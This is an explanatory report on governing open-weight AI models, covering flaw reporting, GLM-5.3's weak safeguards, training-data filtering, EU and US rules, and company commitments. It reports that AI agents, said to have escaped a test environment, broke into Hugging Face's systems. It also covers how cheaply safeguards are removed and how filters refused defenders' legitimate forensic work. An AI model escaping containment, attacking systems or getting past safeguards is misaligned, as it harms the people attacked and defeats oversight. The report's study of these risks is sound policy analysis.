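Users have never had a vote on the site's rules, so the sale would not take one away. They have had some informal influence, through public discussion pages and staff who took part in projects like BigScience. Nvidia's published promises do not guarantee that this influence will continue or that users will have a say in the content policy. Unhappy users could move to another host and copy a model's weights fairly easily, but they would lose the discussions, the links from other software and most of the audience. Nvidia would worry only if a large group left together.

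Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is not complete. Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department was asking in October whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and harm its rivals. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still expected to finish in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. Delangue said that recent leadership changes at Nvidia had not derailed the plan. Regulators could attach conditions, but because a competition case is about rival businesses, those conditions would probably protect other chipmakers and model developers and leave Nvidia free to decide which models are too dangerous to host.

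## Can a community find and fix dangers after a model is released?

A host can act against a dangerous model only if somebody notices the danger and reports it. Software developers have a well-practised routine for this, and AI researchers have been trying to copy it. In September 2026, Anthropic's tests of Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 found bugs in a web browser and a weakness in the model itself, two kinds of problem that need very different responses.

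### A bug in a browser and a weakness in a model

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes how one researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Someone who finds a bug like this normally reports it privately to the browser's maker, at an address for such reports. The finder then keeps it secret, often for up to 90 days, while the maker's programmers write a patch, which may change only a few lines of code. If other products share the faulty code, a body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can alert their makers too. The maker releases the patch with a public notice, and the bug gets a number in a shared catalogue so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously.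 Most browsers then install the update automatically. Attackers read the notices too, but they have fewer computers to attack as browsers are updated.

The routine can't help with a flaw that nobody has found, and Heartbleed went unnoticed for about two years. But once somebody reports a bug, it is usually clear who should do what.

GLM-5.3's weakness was its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but their finding has some independent support. In July, CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, had found that the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2,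 did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

Not everyone would call this a flaw, whereas hardly anyone wants a browser that leaks files. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and a security professional may prefer a model that rarely refuses.

Even if everyone agreed that the safeguards were too weak, whoever found the weakness would still have to decide whom to tell. Z.ai trained the model, but Hugging Face distributes it, other companies may run it for customers, and an unknown number of people hold altered copies. Each of them can deal with part of the problem, and nobody has a complete list.

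Z.ai would also have to retrain the model and publish new weights instead of changing a few lines of code, and the new version might refuse legitimate requests. People who had fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat their work on the new one. A public notice is also riskier, because a trick that defeats the old safeguards keeps working for as long as anyone has the old weights.

Once a fix is released, people still have to install it. A hospital that learns its model gets drug doses wrong will want the corrected version, but someone who uses GLM-5.3 to break into computers will keep the old one, and nobody can force an update on a private machine. A community can therefore repair faults that harm the people running a model, much as it repairs software, but a repair does little about harm those people intend.

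### Who receives the reports

People who find a danger in an AI model, open or closed, often don't know where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws or incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to had not heard of the available channels. Instead, people often use social media to share ways of defeating safeguards, sometimes irresponsibly.

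Four of the 12 systems belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each accepts reports only about its owner's products. None of the 12 belongs to a Chinese developer, and no Chinese developer was among the organisations consulted. Someone who finds a flaw in Qwen can write to Alibaba directly or use one of the other eight systems, which accept reports about any model.

Among those eight, CERT and the American government's cybersecurity agency coordinate with the organisations a report affects, as they have long done for software. Others, such as the AI Incident Database, mainly collect cases of harm so that people can look for patterns. These collections can warn developers about mistakes others have made, but the survey did not find that the AI Incident Database or two similar collections pass their reports to other organisations. None of the eight can retrain a model or remove it from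 Hugging Face.

The forms also range from seven fields to 53, and only three of the systems let people report anonymously. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, although the same trick often works on several models. Few systems advise people on what to do if they discover that a model can make sexual images of children, even though keeping or sending the evidence may be a crime.

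Longpre and colleagues built a single form, also called FLARE-AI, to fix some of this. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise it produces a standard report that the person can send to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face helped develop the form, and several of the organisations involved have agreed to connect their own systems.

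Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to improvements. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also can't yet track a flaw from an original model to its fine-tuned versions, a problem its designers leave for future work. This is a serious gap for open models because so many people use derivatives.

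*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that would let organisations subscribe to reports by tag. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3". People who had built on Llama could presumably subscribe too, so a warning could reach them even though nobody knows who they all are, but it would miss anyone who hadn't subscribed.

Public red-teaming events, where many people try to make a model misbehave, could supply more reports. Visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference took part in one in 2023. These events bring in testers a company would never hire, but more reports alone may not help much, since OpenAI's early prize trial found little that its own testers had not noticed. An event also lasts only a few days, and afterwards someone still has to sort the reports and persuade a developer to act on them.

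### A defence that used an open model

Openness can also help people defend themselves against attacks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in at the company that July by a group of AI agents, which carried out many thousands of actions. The agents used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. This let them run their own code on one of the company's machines, steal passwords and similar credentials, and move through several internal systems over a weekend. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* identifies them as OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment.

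Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Within hours they had reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. They say this would usually have taken days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company.

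GLM-5.2's loose safeguards, which CAISI had described a week earlier, probably helped make it useful here. A rule requiring open models to refuse anything resembling an attack would have left these defenders worse off. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too.

But this is one case, and Hugging Face, which described it, depends on open models for its business. Closed providers could solve part of the problem by giving verified security staff looser filters, and Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards on closed models. It advises other companies to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Running one takes expensive hardware, and one reader asked whether a small company could do anything useful with a much smaller model.

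The two weaknesses in Hugging Face's own software were much easier to fix. The company had closed both by the time it published its account, within days of detecting the break-in. It controlled the machines running the faulty code, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to update.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

People can cheaply remove the safeguards of current open models, and Vonk puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Developers usually add these safeguards after a model has learned something dangerous, so the knowledge remains in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between EleutherAI and AISI, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to keep the model from learning such knowledge.

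Researchers wanted to remove text related to biological weapons from hundreds of millions of training documents. They drew a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology, and kept any training document that contained fewer than two of them. This cleared over 90% of the collection with very little computation. A small AI model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classified the rest. Both steps together used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and discarded every document the word list had caught, about 8% of the total.

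Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about these subjects than an unfiltered one, and on one version of the test they did no better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, adjusting the weights 10,000 times. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own terminology is therefore less likely to make it dangerous by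 accident.

Filtering removes knowledge from a model, but the model can still use knowledge that someone supplies. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in their questions. Someone could do the same by giving such a model the relevant papers or connecting it to a search engine. Circuit breaking, an extra training method that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous subjects, helped against this, but no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Filtering also seems to do little to reduce toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, probably because neither depends on a small set of facts.

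Even "over ten times as much" can be inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text would be the main obstacle. The biology dataset they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. But they don't know how good the material would have to be.

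Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that work with protein sequences instead of words. Developers of such models have already used filtering as a safeguard, because the models could help someone design a dangerous virus. Models trained without viral proteins were worse at tasks involving viruses but performed about the same on other proteins. The effect was larger in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability and cost about $80 for the largest model.

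The filter also worked unevenly. When the model was tested on predicting the effects of mutations, most of the damage was to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while those about the influenza family hardly changed. A developer who reported only the average would give a false impression of safety.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. As another layer of protection, they adjusted the weights once every 50 training steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

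| Model size (parameters) | Text needed after filtering alone | Text needed after filtering and suppression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 times |

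The growing benefit is encouraging because the models people worry about are much larger than these. But two million tokens is only about fifteen books of text, and nobody has shown that the trend continues to a model like Kimi K2, which has about a thousand times as many parameters as the largest of these. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the harmless subject closest to medicine.

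### Which dangers can't wait

Developers can leave some faults until after release without much risk. If a model gives wrong drug doses, relies on stereotypes or writes insecure code, most users would want a better version. Reporting systems could help a great deal with these faults, and so could open weights, because they let outsiders investigate a fault and even publish their own fix.

Before releasing a model, a developer has to address its ability to help with biological weapons or serious hacking, because one person with an old copy could be enough to cause a disaster, and that person has no wish to update. The same applies to tools for undressing people in photographs, although hosts can make these harder for casual users to find.

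Filtering training data looks more promising against biological weapons than against hacking. Much of the relevant biology is specialised knowledge from a small share of the training documents. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have, so a filter strong enough to prevent hacking might ruin the model's ability to program. For hacking, the developer's main choice before release may be whether and when to publish the weights.

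One objection is that the danger looks exaggerated. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports Nathan Lambert's point that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. This fairly challenges the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time and attackers rarely announce which model they use. Hugging Face had a detailed log of its intruder's actions and still couldn't identify the model the intruder had used when it published its account.

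Some test results also seemed reassuring, but only briefly. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 could not take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks on a hacking test called ExploitBench, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. GLM-5.3, announced in August, built complete attacks on ExploitBench almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly.

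### Who would judge a model before release

At present the developer decides whether an open model is safe enough to release. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* how OpenAI prepared to release its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. The company fine-tuned a copy for malicious tasks, concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available, and published the weights. This was more careful than DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. But nobody outside OpenAI oversaw the decision, and the standard depended on what other developers had already released. If every developer may match the most dangerous model available, one careless release lowers the standard for all the others.

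*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered system that would leave most models open to everyone. If a model crossed an agreed danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data. Other people might use it in a controlled environment without downloading the weights. A model that nobody could release safely would stay private.

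The tiers could also apply to particular abilities. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents perform biological tasks, recommends safeguards to prevent models from helping any user evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. It suggests that access to help with designing DNA fragments or operating laboratory robots could be tiered. With an open model, this would mean keeping the riskier abilities out of the public weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement for closed models, with a filtered version for the public and a full one for trusted users.

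Government safety institutes such as AISI would lead in setting the thresholds and test methods, together with specialists in fields like biology and chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues recommend safety cases, in which someone makes precise claims about a model's safety and backs them with evidence and reasoning. Their example for how to involve specialists is the scientific board that advises the international chemical weapons watchdog on new technology.

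Assessment need not cause a long delay. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. Under a tiered system, those three weeks would come before publication, when the result could still affect the decision whether to release the weights.

Z.ai tried something similar with GLM-5.3. It first gave the model only to selected security partners and delayed releasing the weights because of the hacking risk. The delay probably lasted only a few weeks, and the weak safeguards that Fasano and colleagues found suggest that Z.ai didn't use it to solve that problem. Anthropic has been stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This is a company's account of its own programme, but it suggests that even a temporary restriction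 can give defenders a useful head start.

Models offered as restricted downloads can leak, as Meta's first Llama model did within a week. Giving people access to a model without its weights is safer, but it rules out much of the research that makes open models valuable.

A more basic objection is that tiers would give a few assessors power over everyone else. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the most capable models might eventually become too dangerous for any open tier, leaving most of the world without them, and accept that this may be the safest course. Elizabeth Seger led the 2023 paper opposing the release of some models, but in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), she calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

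The assessors would also have their own interests. Most of the institutes belong to governments, some of which compete in AI, so a Chinese company might doubt an American verdict on its model. Even neutral experts can give different advice. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the American National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. Both concluded that AI could not yet create such a weapon by itself, but they focused on different kinds of AI and described the danger with very different urgency. Assessors might therefore disagree about whether to release a model, depending on which report they relied on.

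Several institutes could judge each model and publish their reasons, and developers could be given the right to appeal. Outsiders could then at least challenge a decision based on poor arguments. But the institutes would have to keep some biological tests secret to avoid helping attackers, and the public could not check the results on a model it was not allowed to download. Özcan and colleagues list open-source communities among those who build and support models, not those who evaluate them, and give ordinary users no part in the decision.

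Without tiers, however, the staff of a few companies still decide which weights to publish, and they usually don't have to show their evidence to anyone.

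## How do community norms compare with formal regulation?

A government can require a company to hand over evidence about a model and fine it for refusing, which no community can do. The European Union has used this power most, through the AI Act, a 2024 law whose rules take effect in stages. American and Chinese authorities have written narrower rules, and companies have made voluntary promises to governments.

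### What the EU requires of open models

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act covers anyone who puts a model or an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. Alibaba therefore has to follow the Act when it offers Qwen in Europe. The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system is something people can use directly, such as a chatbot or an image editor, and a model is the part inside it that produces the output.

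The EU AI Act exempts systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are "high-risk", such as software that screens job applicants, or fall under one of the Act's bans or disclosure rules (clause reproduced by Osborne Clarke).

Under EU law, developers of general-purpose models have four main duties: to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models can skip the first two if they publish the weights and describe the model's architecture and use. Under guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, a model does not qualify for this exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or makes very large companies ask permission, as Llama's does. The guidelines allow narrow restrictions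 on dangerous uses, but the Open Source Initiative does not.

The exemption ends when a model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 basic calculations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing one. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

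The threshold can miss strong open models. A common estimate of the calculations used in training is 6 × the parameters active for each token × the number of tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25, above the threshold. Kimi K2 came out a year later and was much better at programming, but it uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. With 15.5 trillion training tokens, its estimate is about 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the threshold. Newer models may well exceed the threshold, but the Commission would have to notice any dangerous model that fell below it.

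People who modify models are mostly outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, they count as the provider of a new model only if the modification took more than about a third of the computing power used for the original. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards for about $1,200 would fall far below that threshold.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

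The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main models are closed, how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Three civil society groups and several researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Test results should be easier to check for open models, since regulators can download the weights and run their own tests, but nobody can tell from the weights how much computing power was used in training.

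### The ban on undressing apps

In late December 2025, the chatbot Grok gained picture editing, and people used it to make and share sexual images of women and girls on the social network X (iKNOW Politics, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). On 7 May 2026, European lawmakers agreed on a ban, according to Euronews (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December.

The AI Act ban covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make sexual material involving children. Under the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the law if such material is the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such material is a foreseeable and repeatable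 result that needs no "significant technical modification".

An open-source licence is no defence, and the second condition could cover an ordinary image editor. But the law is unclear about what happens when somebody removes a safeguard. Deleting one line of code switched off Stable Diffusion's filter, which hardly seems a "significant" change, while fine-tuning a model to undress people probably is one. The explanatory text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added the ban, requires developers to respond when people get around their safeguards. The response only has to be reasonable for the way they released the system, and the text gives open-source releases as an example. A developer could therefore respond by publishing a safer version, without having to retrieve the old copies.

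How the ban applies to hosting sites is also uncertain. Most of the models that AI Forensics tested from Hugging Face's image-editing Spaces would undress a woman on request. A Space is a working system, so the person who publishes one without safeguards could be breaking the law. It is less clear whether Hugging Face, which runs the Space on its computers, counts as a provider too, or whether a bare file of weights counts as a system. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. The Commission could answer these questions in the guidelines.

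The Act bans businesses and public bodies from using any copy of a model to make the prohibited material, but it doesn't apply to people using AI for purely personal purposes. A teenager at home who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate is therefore outside the ban, although criminal law may still apply.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that for small companies it is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million would pay at most €70,000. This lower cap protects small developers from ruin, but it is a weak deterrent for a small company whose whole business is making fake nude images of people.

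Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) show in *Targeted and Ignored* how much the ban depends on enforcement. Shortly before it took effect, they searched 200 websites known for fake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men "depicted in or associated with" such material. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that put their biography or portrait next to a link to an undressing tool. They want the ban to cover such pages and the misuse of open-weight models.

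Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, applies to online platforms and search engines but not to stand-alone undressing apps, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* explains. The Act's strongest duties cover only the largest platforms, while Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small sites. The EU also sets no fixed deadline for removing fake sexual images, whereas American and British rules now set a 48-hour limit. The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), describes new British criminal offences that cover the tools themselves.

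The Commission is also looking at how people find these apps. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it has questioned Google, Apple and Meta. Pressure on app stores and advertising could keep many casual users away, but it would do little about models that people download and run themselves.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them and reduce the risks, but it gives little detail. The EU filled in the detail through co-regulation, in which outsiders write the rules and a public authority gives them legal effect.

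The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice. About 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and collected written comments on each. They also held workshops and decided which comments to accept. Model developers had separate workshops with the experts, and two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave companies too much influence.

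The final text of the Code came out in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The safety chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Özcan and colleagues explain that because a developer can't easily monitor misuse of downloaded weights, the Code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model.

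OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the Code by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had signed. So most of the companies whose open models people were using were not signatories.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act's duties apply either way. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and the Commission will mainly check whether it does. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way and can expect more questions. This gives large companies a good reason to sign, but it matters less to developers who doubt that the Commission will ever pursue them.

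One commitment in the Code requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and providing independent assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, studies how to interpret this commitment and includes a detailed checklist. OpenAI has departments that can divide up these jobs, but a volunteer project like BigScience would have trouble naming anyone to hold them.

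People outside the industry now have a formal role under the Act. Uuk reports that the Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and one from a Portuguese AI company. The forum advises the Commission but can't make decisions.

### American and Chinese rules

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which many open-model users had opposed, and in September 2025 signed a milder law, SB 53. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own framework.

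SB 53 makes no exception for open models, but it doesn't require developers to be able to shut their models down. SB-1047 did, although by the time it passed, lawmakers had limited that requirement to copies under the developer's control. By the estimate above, Kimi K2 used about 3% of the computing power needed to fall under SB 53.

The main federal arrangement is voluntary. Several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. None of the six companies is Chinese. Meta and Nvidia publish open models, so auditors could look at how they decide what to release.

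China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Copies of Qwen already online would therefore stay available. But a new model's weights aren't public until the developer releases them, so officials might be able to delay or block the release. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse, though export controls also serve economic and political aims.

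These rules affect different people:

| Rule | Original developers | People who modify models | Hosting sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act rules for models | Yes, with fewer duties for most open-source models | Only after very extensive retraining | No |
| EU ban on undressing apps | If they release a system that meets its conditions | If they release such a system | Unclear |
| Digital Services Act | No | No | Yes, if they count as online platforms |
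| California's SB 53 | Only those with the largest models | Hardly ever | No |
| China's draft export controls | Chinese developers of listed technologies | Probably not, if the model is already public | Probably not |
| White House Accord | Only companies that signed | No | No, although Nvidia may soon own Hugging Face |

Most of these rules target the companies that train models, because lawmakers can identify and fine them. Hundreds of thousands of people modify the models, many of them anonymously. Targeting developers makes sense for dangers they can prevent before release, but it leaves what happens after release mostly to licences and hosting sites.

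### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden administration, beginning in 2023, on subjects such as testing models and protecting unreleased weights. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

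The 16 companies scored only a little over half on average. OpenAI did best, with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. The study counted only public information, so some companies may have had good security that they didn't describe, but the public can't rely on a promise if it can't check whether the company kept it.

Companies can also keep a promise that doesn't require much. At the 2024 Seoul summit, developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve published by then, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The criteria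 were demanding, and a document can't show how a company behaves. Still, most companies hadn't specified what would make them pause development.

Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. Chinese developers made similar commitments but have also published few safety results.

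Voluntary promises may still be useful. Several companies published frameworks they might not otherwise have written, and Wang and colleagues could hold companies to account only because the promises existed. Nobody has compared these companies with similar ones that promised nothing, so it is hard to say how much difference the promises made. There is no equivalent score for the AI Act, since the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on models for only four months.

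California's law makes one kind of promise binding by letting the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This should make companies more careful to follow their frameworks, but it could also lead them to write vaguer ones, which are harder to break.

### Norms and law side by side

| | Community norms | Formal regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hugging Face's chief executive responded to GPT-4chan within three days, but the site took another year to publish a list of banned content for models | The EU ban took effect about eleven months after the Grok scandal, while the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems |
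| Expertise | Security researchers persuaded GitHub to narrow a rule that would have removed useful code | Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's Code, but the Act's computing threshold would have missed Kimi K2 |
| Voice for those harmed | Civitai carried thousands of models of real people until payment companies objected | Elected lawmakers banned undressing apps, but victims still have to find and report the images themselves (Shultz and colleagues) |
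| Reach across borders | Hugging Face's rules apply to uploaders in every country, but models banned from Civitai moved there anyway | The AI Act covers foreign providers, but much of the harm comes from small sites that are often offshore (Shultz and colleagues) |
| Penalties | Hugging Face removed some models of real people but left their most prolific uploaders on the site | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for breaking the EU ban (Jarovsky) |
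| Copies already downloaded | Civitai's ban didn't affect files that people had saved | Regulators can punish some uses of an old copy but can't delete it |

Community norms and formal regulation differ less in speed than people often assume. A host can remove one model in an afternoon, faster than any parliament can act, but writing a general rule takes both much longer, and Hugging Face needed about as long as the EU did. Law is slower when it depends on technical standards. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, partly because the standards weren't ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the reform was mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

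Communities have a clearer advantage in expertise, at least when the affected experts belong to them. Security researchers immediately understood how GitHub's first proposal would harm their work. But communities of programmers know little about the experience of a woman who finds a fake sexual image of herself, and what hosts have tolerated reflects that.

Law gives people harmed by AI models a stronger voice than community norms do, because they can vote and their representatives can act for them without knowing which model caused the harm. This advantage is imperfect, since most victims have much less influence than the European lawmakers who voted on the ban, some of whom were themselves targets of fake images.

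Neither norms nor law can recall a downloaded model. Özcan and colleagues mention a report that the Chinese military had used Meta's models although the licence forbade it, and Meta had no practical way to take them back. The Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a model. This works for a closed model, but for an open one the order would reach only the official download page and perhaps cooperative hosts. Law can still discourage businesses with something to lose from using old copies, but it is unlikely to deter criminals who are already breaking more serious laws.

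### The argument over early restrictions

In July 2026, as people in Washington discussed restricting open models, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter accepts that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and opposes "premature restrictions".

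Early reports differ on whether OpenAI signed the letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, because the list of signatories grew. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on 24 July, without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported the next day that OpenAI had joined. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, described OpenAI as a later signatory. Microsoft's August list includes OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

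Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and other companies build products on those models. Fortune (2026) questioned how genuine their support was. But EleutherAI and Mozilla signed too, and a conclusion isn't false just because a company has an interest in it. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in is a real example of the defensive benefit.

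Özcan and colleagues point out that if we wait for demonstrated harm, the model responsible will already be on many computers. They add that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. They want developers to release the most capable models only after showing that they can manage the risks, with tiers of access for the rest. This is the best argument for binding limits, and it applies most strongly to help with biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic.

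Supporters of the letter can reply that a limit in one country may not reduce the danger. If the United States banned open weights, anybody could still download Kimi or GLM. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) opposes a ban for this reason, though he accepts that open models probably need their own safety rules. He wants the government to promise American developers tens of billions of dollars for open models that meet set standards for performance and safety, and to pay only on delivery. He also thinks China would be more willing to agree to common limits if American companies had leading open models that the limits would also restrict.

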